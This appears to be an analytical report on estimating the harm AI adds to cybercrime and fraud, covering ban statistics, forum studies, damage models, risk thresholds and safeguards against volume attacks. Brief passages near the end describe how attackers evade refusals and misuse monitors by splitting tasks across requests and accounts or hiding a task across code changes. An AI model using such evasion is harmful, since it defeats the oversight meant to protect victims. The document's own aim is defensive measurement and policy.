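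Anthropic has published a broader analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This is much better evidence than a handful of chosen cases, but it covers only people who got caught breaking Anthropic's cyber rules. Malware is also probably easier to recognise than a scammer's request to translate a friendly message. The figure therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of criminals who use AI write malware with it.

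Changes in the number of bans are hard to interpret because they can reflect changes in detection as well as in misuse. If 1,000 accounts misuse a model every year and the developer's detection rate improves from 10% to 20%, bans double from 100 to 200 while misuse stays the same.

### What criminals write on forums

Researchers who study criminal forums don't depend on a developer's detection system. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. The researchers selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI-related terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. They later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

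The study found wide interest in AI but little disruption. Novices benefited little from AI coding tools and were usually better off with ready-made scripts. Skilled users saved some time, much as legitimate programmers do. The main effects were in activities that criminals had already automated, including social media bots, websites built to collect advertising money and some romance scams. Discussion of "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold for crime, was mostly speculation and requests for free access. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

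This conflicts with Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Part of the disagreement comes from studying different people. The forums are open to anyone, while Anthropic's cases include established data thieves and a commercial app studio. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see closed groups, and that AI-assisted corporate fraud seems to happen in more professional operations. They argue that if AI were transforming crime, sellers would already be offering tools and guides on the forums. This inference is reasonable for ordinary offenders but weak for organised gangs that don't need to sell their methods.

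Although the two sources reach different conclusions, both describe AI taking over routine work, such as writing to victims and running accounts. From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw forum users adopt Claude widely for general programming. They also saw many people announce a finished AI-assisted project and then complain that they couldn't make money from it. These complaints are some of the best available evidence for the reassuring reading, because they show that faster programming alone often doesn't produce a profitable crime.

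Safeguards also seem to make a difference. By late 2024, users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of services that evade safeguards. A sharp fall in prices could mean that safeguards had become easier to evade. In 2023, one seller charged $1 each for fake nude images of real people, or $75 for 90. The team's overall advice is "don't panic", but it considers harassment a more urgent concern than traditional cybercrime.

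In *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues examined 373,024 posts and comments, dated up to January 2026, from nine fraud and hacking communities on the dark-web forum Dread. Only 0.30% of them contained AI terms. Mentions rose from an average of 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards, and 62% came from the hacking community. The bank fraud and money laundering communities together had eight mentions in almost 18,000 posts and comments.

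That near-absence fits the earlier evidence that moving money is a limit AI does little to remove. It doesn't show that fraudsters rarely use AI, since someone who translates messages with ChatGPT has no reason to say so. The search terms were mostly product names and phrases such as "deepfake", and didn't include "AI" on its own. The data also end in the month when Hughes and colleagues saw Claude's adoption start to rise sharply. Even in the hacking community, AI terms appeared in only 1.04% of posts and comments, so Sundriyal and colleagues' claim that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge is far too strong.

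### Counting one source twice

Several reports can repeat a figure that comes from a single set of data. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for ordinary ones, and says AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match the volunteer experiment by Heiding and colleagues, so they almost certainly come from that experiment and not from attacks on Microsoft's customers. Unless Microsoft produces separate data, an assessor should count the report and the experiment as one source, with all the limits of a small trial.

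The same campaign can also appear in two developers' reports. In July 2026, Microsoft described CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's September report covers a Russian espionage group that used this method, and refers to Microsoft's account. Adding the victims from both reports could count some twice. Companies also share findings, as Anthropic did in the dating-app case, so later reports from other developers may describe different parts of one operation.

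News coverage and commentary can also make one source look like several. CyberScoop's article on AI in existing criminal workflows relies on OpenAI's October 2025 report, and the 67.3% figure that Mishcon de Reya cites comes from Anthropic's data on 832 accounts. An assessor should trace each figure to whoever first measured it, then compare dates, targets, internet addresses and group names to check whether two reports describe the same case.

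## Estimating the total harm

To find what AI adds to the harm from an attack, an assessor makes the same calculation twice, once with AI and once without, and subtracts:

aggregate harm = attempts × success rate × loss per victim

harm added by AI = aggregate harm with AI − aggregate harm without AI

Multiplying the number of approaches by the success rate and the mean loss gives the wrong total when attackers approach the same people repeatedly. Suppose a scam can reach 2 million people, of whom 1%, or 20,000, are susceptible. Each approach succeeds with 5% of the susceptible people, and each victim loses $1,200 on average. If the scammers approach everyone once a month, they defraud 1,000 people of a total of $1.2 million in the first month.

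Now suppose AI lets them approach everyone 20 times a month. Multiplying by 20 gives 20,000 victims and $24 million, but this counts some people more than once. If nobody pays twice, the share of susceptible people caught after *n* approaches is:

share caught = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

After 20 approaches, the scammers have caught 64% of them, or about 12,830 people, and taken $15.4 million.

| Period | Losses at one approach a month | Losses at 20 a month | Added by AI |
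|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $1.2 million | $15.4 million | $14.2 million |
| First year | $11.0 million | $24.0 million | $13.0 million |

AI adds less harm over the whole year than in the first month, because the slower scammers gradually reach many of the same victims. An assessor who multiplied the first month's difference by 12 would get $170 million, which is 13 times too high. That would be right only if 20,000 new susceptible people replaced the previous ones every month. Real pools refill at some rate between zero and full monthly replacement, as people grow old, fall ill or start to invest, so the assessor needs to estimate that rate.

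### Correcting the simple product

An assessment should count victims and thefts separately, because some victims lose money twice. If one in four victims stays as susceptible as before, the first month brings about 14,250 thefts and $17.1 million in losses. Criminals also seek out earlier victims for recovery scams, in which they pose as lawyers or officials who can get stolen money back. ASIS International reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, or about $133,000 per complaint.

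Attackers who take up a new method may give up an old one. If the gang in the example dropped an invoice fraud that took $4 million a year, AI added $9 million in the first year instead of $13 million. Switching can also make a defence look better than it is. A bank that blocks more payments may report less fraud while the same criminals move to another bank's customers.

Better defences reduce total harm, but often by less than they reduce the success rate. If public warnings cut the success rate per approach from 5% to 3%, first-month losses fall from $15.4 million to $10.9 million. That is a 29% drop in losses for a 40% cut in the success rate, because the scammers can try again with people who escape. By the end of the year, they have defrauded nearly all 20,000 targets at either rate. A defence that limits the number of approaches, or permanently teaches people to recognise the scam,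 would reduce the total more.

A few very large losses can dominate the average. The mean of $1,200 could come from 99% of victims losing $500 each and 1% losing $70,500. That 1% would account for 59% of the money, but a sample of 100 victims would have a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case the sample mean would be $500. Real losses are similarly uneven. According to Quartz (2026), Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, and losses of $100,000 or more made up 68% of that total. In one insurer's data, described by SecurityBrief US, ransomware made up 5.8% of claims but 73% of losses, so the average ransomware claim cost about 44 times as much as the average other claim.

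Events that may not happen in a given year need a separate estimate. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* describes a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. When respondents considered a world in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, their median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. An average of the past few years' losses would leave out this increase in risk.

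### Losses reported in the United States

Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025, in more than a million complaints, according to SecureWorld (2026). The 2024 total was $16.6 billion. The FBI's annual report had a section on AI for the first time, covering 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses.

The AI complaints averaged about $40,000 each, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This is weak evidence that AI makes a scam more damaging. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages, though some may blame AI for a scam run entirely by people.

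The FTC received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion of the 2025 losses. An assessor shouldn't add the FTC's total to the FBI's, because the same loss may appear in both. The FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

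Figures for exposure to scams are much larger and harder to convert into estimates of losses. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. The company also expected about $16 billion, a tenth of its 2024 revenue, to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, though it later called that estimate rough and overly inclusive. At that daily rate, users would see about 5.5 trillion scam advertisements a year. If these led to $50 billion in losses, the average loss would be about one cent per advertisement, so a tiny error in the estimated success rate would change the total by billions of dollars. The count also doesn't show how many of the advertisements were made with the help of AI.

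### GovAI's estimate of global damage

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, provides the most useful worldwide baseline. It reviews 27 existing estimates and produces a new one of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The new estimate covers online fraud as well as hacking, and has three parts.

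| Part | Starting point | Main assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and institutions: losses and repairs | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | All incidents together cost three times as much as the worst one; costs grow with GDP | $200 billion |
| Individuals: money lost | Survey of about 10,000 US adults in 2020 | The survey's six crimes are 30% of the total; losses grow with GDP | $200 billion |
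| Prevention | Market researchers' figures for security spending | Half of about $200 billion goes on prevention | $100 billion |

For businesses, the calculation starts with the 43% that had a breach or attack in the past year. Of these, 16% suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Averaged over all businesses in the survey, that is about $726 each. The team multiplied this figure by three to cover other incidents, by 1.4 million for the number of UK businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to go from the UK to the world.

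The factor of three is a judgement, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The businesses that reported breaches or attacks had about 20 a year on average. The global figure would be about $60 billion if only the worst one cost each business anything, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost as much as the worst. Lukosiute and colleagues reasonably expect the true figure to be closer to the low end, since most incidents do little damage.

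The figure for individuals has a more serious problem. The survey implies a loss of $49 per adult per year from six kinds of crime, which the team scaled up to cover the kinds the survey left out. Their table gives the survey's share of all cybercrime as 14%, but the formula beside it divides by 30%, which gives about $207 billion worldwide. Dividing by 14% would give about $440 billion and raise the total to roughly $740 billion. That total is still inside the published interval, so an assessor can be more confident in the interval than in the central estimate.

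On the central estimate, a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year. Adding the same amount would take a 10% rise if the true baseline is $1 trillion, or a doubling if it is $100 billion.

### Why published totals differ so widely

Some published totals are 20 times GovAI's. Braue (2025) reports in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* that the research company Cybersecurity Ventures predicted a total of $10.5 trillion for 2025. Lukosiute and colleagues list a similar figure, $9.5 trillion for 2024, among estimates with no published method. They add that security vendors gain publicity from large numbers.

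Other totals measure the damage criminals could do rather than the damage they have done. In 2018 the think tank RAND published three models, which estimate total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two don't account for how likely an attack is. The second treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third takes the share of revenue lost in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually severe, and applies it to whole industries.

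Adjusting for under-reporting can change an estimate of total losses nearly tenfold. Lukosiute and colleagues start from the FBI's figure for 2024 losses and assume that losses elsewhere are in proportion to GDP. Their world total is about $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses, and about $70 billion if they report 90%. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the US cost for 2025 at about seven times the FBI's figure. It applies the same factor to losses from AI-enabled fraud, raising the estimate from $893 million to $6.3 billion. But people who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it. If so, unreported losses are smaller on average, and a single multiplier overstates the total.

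Surveys don't need that multiplier, but a single false answer can greatly inflate their estimates, as Florêncio and Herley described in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). In a survey of 1,000 people that represents 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who wrongly claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total. Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

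GovAI's figure for individuals could have the same problem. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49 per adult, but only about 1.1% of respondents, or roughly 108 people, reported losing money that way. If every answer had equal weight, one false claim of $50,000 would add about $21 billion to the global estimate. An assessor who uses a survey should check how much the total falls without the few largest answers, but keep them in the estimate because some very large losses are real.

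Totals also differ in which costs they include. The FBI mostly counts money that went to criminals. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by Ross Anderson and colleagues, also counts spending on prevention, such as spam filters and antivirus software. Their earlier study, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), found an imbalance in spam similar to the one Rao and Reiley found. A botnet that sent about a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. Before comparing two totals, an assessor should separate direct losses, repairs, prevention and indirect costs such as lost business.

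### SaferAI's models

Murray and colleagues, led by the research organisation SaferAI, worked in the other direction, building up from their nine attack scenarios. They first estimated what the four factors in their damage formula would be without useful AI, using incident records, police sources and security companies' data. They divided the success rate into steps, such as entering a network and moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the overall probability is a product:

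probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Small gains at each step therefore compound. If AI raised the chance of completing each of five steps from 60% to 70%, the attack's overall chance of success would rise from 7.8% to 16.8%.

The figures for attacks that use AI come from benchmark scores and expert judgement. The benchmarks are BountyBench and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each expert considers a model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then estimates, for example, how likely a ransomware gang with that model would be to get into a small company's network. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's plain-language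 account, estimates that doing this for one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, which is why language models stood in for the experts in the other eight scenarios.

The team then turned each set of answers into a probability distribution and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to get a yearly damage figure. Over many runs, the spread of these figures reflected both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

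Of the nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase in estimated damage with the AI of late 2025. In most scenarios, the estimates were higher still for a model that could solve every benchmark task. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change in damage. The simulated experts' reasons for this included limited infrastructure and a greater risk of being caught, which fits the earlier evidence that accounts and payments limit throughput.

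The phishing result is weak evidence about fraud because it rests on simulated experts and neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive anyone. In the one scenario that humans also estimated, ransomware against small companies, they expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. In the models, AI reduced the damage from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts gave ranges narrower than the baseline's, which removed the rare, very large losses that had raised the baseline's average.

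The most important criticism is of the assumption that the factors are independent and defences stay the same. Commenting on SaferAI's account, a reader named Fabien argued that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable and that defenders would respond to heavy losses. He would prefer to ask experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that estimating the factors separately shows where they disagree, but accepted that the static models were probably the biggest drawback.

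Fabien's objection is strong for cheap attacks. By the break-even rule, a higher success rate attracts more attackers, so the success rate and the number of attackers can't be independent. An assessor could use the detailed model to find which factor matters, and ask the same experts to estimate the total harm as a check. SaferAI would like to try both.

### Attributing a rise to AI

Counting all losses from attacks that use AI can overstate the harm AI caused, because some of those losses would have happened without it. In the second case of the invented scam, AI makes every approach, so the count would include all $24 million lost that year. The scammers would have taken $11 million without AI, so AI added $13 million, or 54% of the total.

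The FBI's figures don't show how much AI contributed to the increase in reported losses in 2025. Losses rose by $4.3 billion, and those labelled as AI-related equal about a fifth of that. But the FBI published no comparable AI figure for 2024, some of the scams would have happened without AI, and many victims of AI-assisted scams will not have mentioned AI in their reports.

Insurance data have a similar gap. Resilience, the insurer behind the ransomware figures, found no losses in the first half of 2026 from AI-specific attacks, such as hidden instructions that hijack a company's AI system. In that period, phishing, other deception and transfer fraud accounted for 85.3% of its clients' losses, up from 17.7% in the first half of 2024. Resilience takes this as a sign that AI is making familiar methods more damaging. That may be right, but a few large claims could change the percentages substantially,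 and a share can rise because other losses fell.

Comparing two kinds of crime gives better evidence, but the measurement has to include tracking where gangs move. Suppose romance scam losses rise from $100 million to $180 million, while losses from a similar fraud that AI hardly helps rise from $100 million to $130 million. If both would have grown at the same rate without AI, AI seems to have added $50 million. Now suppose the second fraud would have reached $140 million if some gangs hadn't left it for romance scams. Then AI added $40 million to romance scam losses and reduced losses from the other fraud by $10 million, a net increase of $30 million.

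Global totals of harm are so uncertain that Lukosiute and colleagues conclude no increase of the size they discuss would be directly detectable in them. They propose choosing a set of typical attacks, weighted by how much damage each does, and tracking signs of AI use in each, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in staffing at scam operations. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then use this evidence to estimate how much harm AI had added, though the estimate would still be a judgement.

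The harm added by a single new model is measured against a baseline that includes older models. If older models already allowed 15 approaches a month in the invented scam, scammers using them would catch almost all 20,000 susceptible people within the year, and a new model that allowed 20 would add almost no victims.

### Reporting a range

Changing one input at a time shows which inputs deserve more research. The table shows how each change affects the harm that AI adds in the invented scam's first year, assuming that the pool does not refill. That harm is $13.0 million in the central case.

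| Input | Central value | Added harm if halved | Added harm if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible share | 1% | $6.5 million | $25.9 million |
| Mean loss | $1,200 | $6.5 million | $25.9 million |
| Success rate per approach | 5% | $17.7 million | $6.8 million |
| Approaches a month without AI | 1 | $17.6 million | $7.0 million |
| Approaches a month with AI | 20 | $12.9 million | $13.0 million |

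The number of approaches with AI, which an evaluator would find easiest to measure, hardly matters here, because 10 a month already exhaust the pool. A higher success rate reduces AI's contribution, because the scammers would then have caught most of the victims without it. The refill rate matters more than anything in the table, because it can raise the estimate from $13 million to $170 million. If the pool refills quickly, the number of approaches matters again.

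Combining all the lowest values and all the highest values gives too wide a range. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the susceptible share lies between half and double its central value, and equally sure about the mean loss. If the two are independent and log-normally distributed (so an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it), the combined 90% range extends a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7, either side of the central estimate, from $4.9 million to $35 million. Multiplying the two lows and the two highs gives $3.2 million to $52 million. For more complicated estimates, a Monte Carlo simulation can combine the ranges.

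The assessor should report the range with the period it covers, the types of cost included, what it assumes would happen without AI, and the refill rate. If rare, very large losses are possible, the assessor should also give the chance that yearly harm exceeds a stated sum. Two threats with the same expected damage of $10 million a year need different preparations if one causes that much damage every year and the other has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion.

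### Harm that money misses

Lost time is the easiest of the other harms to estimate. If each approach in the invented scam takes ten seconds to dismiss, 20 approaches a month to 2 million people use up about 1.3 million hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $26.7 million, more than the scammers steal. With one approach a month, the lost time would be worth $1.3 million. AI therefore adds about $25 million in lost time, nearly twice what it adds in stolen money. Once the pool of likely victims is exhausted, extra approaches bring the scammers almost nothing but still take up everyone else's time.

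The total should include spending on defence only if people would not have spent the money without AI. The assessor also has to avoid counting the benefit of that spending twice. If a bank pays $5 million for better checks and they prevent $8 million in thefts, the loss figures already exclude those thefts, so the assessor adds the $5 million without subtracting the $8 million.

Fear and lost trust are harder to value in money. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out victims' trauma and the loss of confidence in online services, and say the harms they couldn't measure may well exceed those they could. An assessor can still record signs of them, such as how many victims seek treatment, how many people stop banking online and how many genuine calls from banks or hospitals go unanswered. For hoax calls, responder hours and time in lockdown can replace the loss per victim in the formula.

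Scam workers can be victims too. UN estimates cited by Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be held and forced to run online scams. AI could reduce this harm if software becomes cheaper than forced labour, or increase it if each worker becomes more profitable. The amount of money stolen doesn't measure this harm, so the number of people held should be reported alongside the financial total.

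## Turning the estimates into thresholds and safeguards

An estimate of what AI adds to an attack affects a decision only if a developer or regulator has chosen in advance the figure at which it will act. This trigger can be the price of a completed attack, the number of attacks per operator, or the amount of harm per year.

### Cost, volume and harm triggers

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
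|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A completed fraud costs less than $100 | Attacks that become profitable, even before criminals adopt them | Hoaxes and harassment, where profit matters little | Test with a wasteful set-up that makes each success expensive |
| Volume | One operator can complete 50 frauds a day | Parallelism, even when attackers use stolen access and pay nothing | Growth in the number of operators | Give the test too few payment accounts, so that volume stays low |
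| Harm | AI adds 10% to yearly losses from a crime | Any mix of more attackers, attempts and successes | Harm that nobody reports or prices | Choose low inputs or a high baseline |

Companies have already tried cost and productivity triggers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the AI company Magic, which applies if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI framework proposed a trigger for models that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped it, for unknown reasons.

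Triggers that measure a change need a fixed starting point. Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for comparing each model with earlier AI systems, which can make growing danger look normal. If four models in a row each halve the price of an attack, the price falls to a sixteenth, but no single model cuts it tenfold. A trigger set in dollars avoids this problem. For a fraud that takes $500 from each victim, the break-even rule suggests a trigger of $500 per success.

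When the cost per success is uncertain, the rule should use the low end of the estimate, which gives developers a reason to run more tests and narrow the range. Irregular's network challenge cost $965 per success, but with only one success in 24 runs, the true figure could be as low as $190. A rule that applies below $500 would cover this case if it used the low end, but not if it used the central estimate.

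Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum trigger for hacking. A model meets it when its success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, with 100 million tokens per attempt, is distinguishable from zero. They define this as a lower confidence bound above zero, but with their statistical method a single success is always enough, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would set off the trigger in 18% of ten-attempt tests and 87% of 100-attempt tests. They rightly want the number of attempts fixed beforehand, and it would be safer for someone other than the developer to choose it.

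Their trigger is also a poor match for their own harm estimate. About 73% of the harm they attribute to AI comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, a share they describe as a modelling choice. A model could make all of these much cheaper without finishing a 32-step intrusion.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a risk threshold might require that the chance of criminals using a model to do a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

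Risk thresholds deal directly with what society cares about, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a ransomware example to show how to work backwards from harm to something testable. In the example, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $800,000 of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. Suppose a regulator will tolerate another $50 million a year. If nothing else changes, each group could make about 298 attacks a year, or succeed 9.5% of the time, before reaching the limit.

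Those two figures could serve as triggers, but only if the assessor also checks the combined effect of the number of attacks and the success rate. If AI raised the number of attacks to 250 and the success rate to 8%, neither trigger would be reached, yet the damage would be $160 million, which exceeds the limit.

Companies have an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that different assessors estimate different steps of an attack. They also describe industries that use two thresholds. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Two thresholds would also suit cheap attacks. Crossing the lower one would trigger rate limits and account checks, and crossing the upper one would halt release.

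### Whether a 10% rise or a doubling should count

Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI ask how much AI would have to increase cybercrime before developers should act, for example by 10% or by 100%. Their central baseline is $500 billion a year, so a 10% rise would add $50 billion a year and a doubling would add $500 billion. The $1 billion figure in California's AI law equals a rise of only 0.2%, though the law applies it to a single incident.

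A doubling is far too lenient a trigger for cybercrime as a whole, and even a 10% trigger can miss large increases in particular crimes. If a type of fraud that costs $1 billion a year doubled, it would add only 0.2% to the total. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that their proposed expert panel could judge each category separately, for example against a 20% rise. That would catch the doubled fraud, but it would also give an extra $2 million from a $10 million crime the same weight as an extra $20 billion from a $100 billion one.

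A threshold set as a dollar amount for each category is better than one set as a percentage increase. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about deaths: a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks. Since crime statistics are too poor to reveal most increases in harm, the assessor has to compare the threshold with an estimate based on cost, volume and success rates.

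Developers may have to make such estimates anyway. The European Union's Code of Practice lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk, and Lukosiute and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't require a single catastrophic event. It could cover many smaller attacks, although "sophisticated" doesn't describe simple fraud well.

### Measuring uplift with human participants

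Testing a model by itself doesn't show how much more a criminal could do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose experiments that compare people using ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is:

uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

The ratio of performance with AI to performance without it depends on how performance is measured. If people write a convincing message 80% of the time without AI and 90% with it, the ratio is about 1.1. If they complete 10 frauds a day without AI and 60 with it, the ratio is 6. An assessor of cheap attacks should use completed attacks per day. Testing the model alone is also useful, because if it does as well without a person, one operator can run many copies at once.

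Because real attacks would be unethical, the researchers recommend harmless substitute tasks, along with checks that performance on them predicts performance on similar tasks. They also want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of such an effect, but that threshold is much too high for fraud. A study sized to detect it could easily miss a doubling, and doubling an already common fraud would do enormous harm.

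Assessors have little existing work to build on. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of this kind, eight on biological, chemical or similar weapons, one on hacking and none on fraud. They want developers to publish the scores from all three conditions with confidence intervals, and regulators to require a review when the ratio exceeds a set value. A ratio has the same weakness as a percentage, so assessors should convert it into extra attacks and losses before comparing it with a harm trigger.

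CSIS has a broader list of what evaluations should record:

- the harmful outcome and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the attacker and the resources they already have
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

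### Why refusing single requests works poorly

A criminal can get a lot of help from requests an honest person might also make. OpenAI puts translating text, modifying code and creating a website in a "gray zone", where the purpose depends on the context. After their openly malicious requests were refused, one malware developer asked for separate pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets.

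Suppose one user in 10,000 is a scammer, and scammers are five times as likely as other users to ask for a certain kind of translation. After one such request, the chance that the user is a scammer is only about one in 2,000, so refusing would mostly hurt honest people. After six independent signals of the same strength, the chance is about 61%. Real signals overlap, so a developer would need more than six to reach that level, but a pattern of requests can justify action even when no single request would.

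Attackers can hide the pattern by dividing the work. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to handle a single kind of task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that mixing in random harmless tasks makes a divided attack harder to recognise. It also cites a study in which a hidden task was spread over several code changes, and every monitor missed it, even with more of the history, except one that kept track of growing suspicion.

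The right measure of a monitor is the share of misuse it catches at a chosen false-alarm rate. If scammers run 1,000 of 10 million accounts, a monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 900 scammers and about 100,000 honest users. A monitor with a 40% catch rate and a 0.01% false-alarm rate would flag 400 scammers and about 1,000 honest users, few enough for staff to review.

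### Safeguards against volume

CSIS advises aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI weakens. For cheap attacks, that means making it harder to multiply accounts, conversations and payments.

| Safeguard | What it limits | How attackers may get around it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Supply of new accounts | Stolen identities or access keys | Share of false identities accepted |
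| Rate limits | Attempts per account | More accounts | Attempts one person can make across all accounts |
| Detection across accounts | Life of a whole operation | Using several developers' models | Catch rate at a set false-alarm rate |
| Monitoring after release | Time that misuse goes unnoticed | Private open-weight models | Days from first misuse to a ban |
| Data sharing with banks and phone companies | Payments and calls that get through | New bank accounts and numbers | Hours from warning to block |

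The break-even rule shows how strict account checks and bans have to be. They add this much to the attacker's costs:

added cost per success = price of an account ÷ (attempts before a ban × success rate)

In the first invented fraud, each success costs $50 and brings in $500. If a new account costs $20 and is banned after 20 attempts, then at a 1% success rate, bans raise the cost of each success by $100, to $150. The fraud is still profitable, but people with less than $150 to lose are no longer worth targeting. To make it unprofitable, the developer would have to ban each account after about four attempts.

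Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Getting below $1 billion would mean cutting harmful use to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted access. The inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, so 1.5% is not a reliable target. Still, a developer that relies on restricted access should publish evidence of how often its checks fail, including how often users evade monitoring, take over accounts or get access through someone else.

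Sharing data with banks and phone companies deserves more attention than it gets, because scammers are often limited more by their ability to collect payments than by their ability to send messages. A developer that finds a scam network may hold bank details, cryptocurrency addresses and phone numbers from the scammers' messages. OpenAI reports sharing indicators with "industry partners", but those partners may not include banks. Banks could tell the developer which accounts received stolen money, which would help show whether clicks led to payments. Privacy law may restrict these exchanges, so the developer should share specific identifiers instead of whole conversations.

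Monitoring after release should also include repeating the cost tests as prices fall.

### Objections to acting on volume

The abilities that help attackers also help honest users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country cut off from advanced models would lose defensive capability as well as productivity, and notes that banks use machine learning at scale to detect fraud. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. These defensive uses are a good reason to limit unusual volume from unverified accounts before limiting the ability itself. A legitimate call centre can prove its identity and get a higher limit.

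An assessor should also subtract the benefit to defenders. Anterola and colleagues leave this benefit out of their main estimate. If better defences cancelled 75% of the harm from phishing and other common attacks, the total would fall from $68 billion to about $31 billion.

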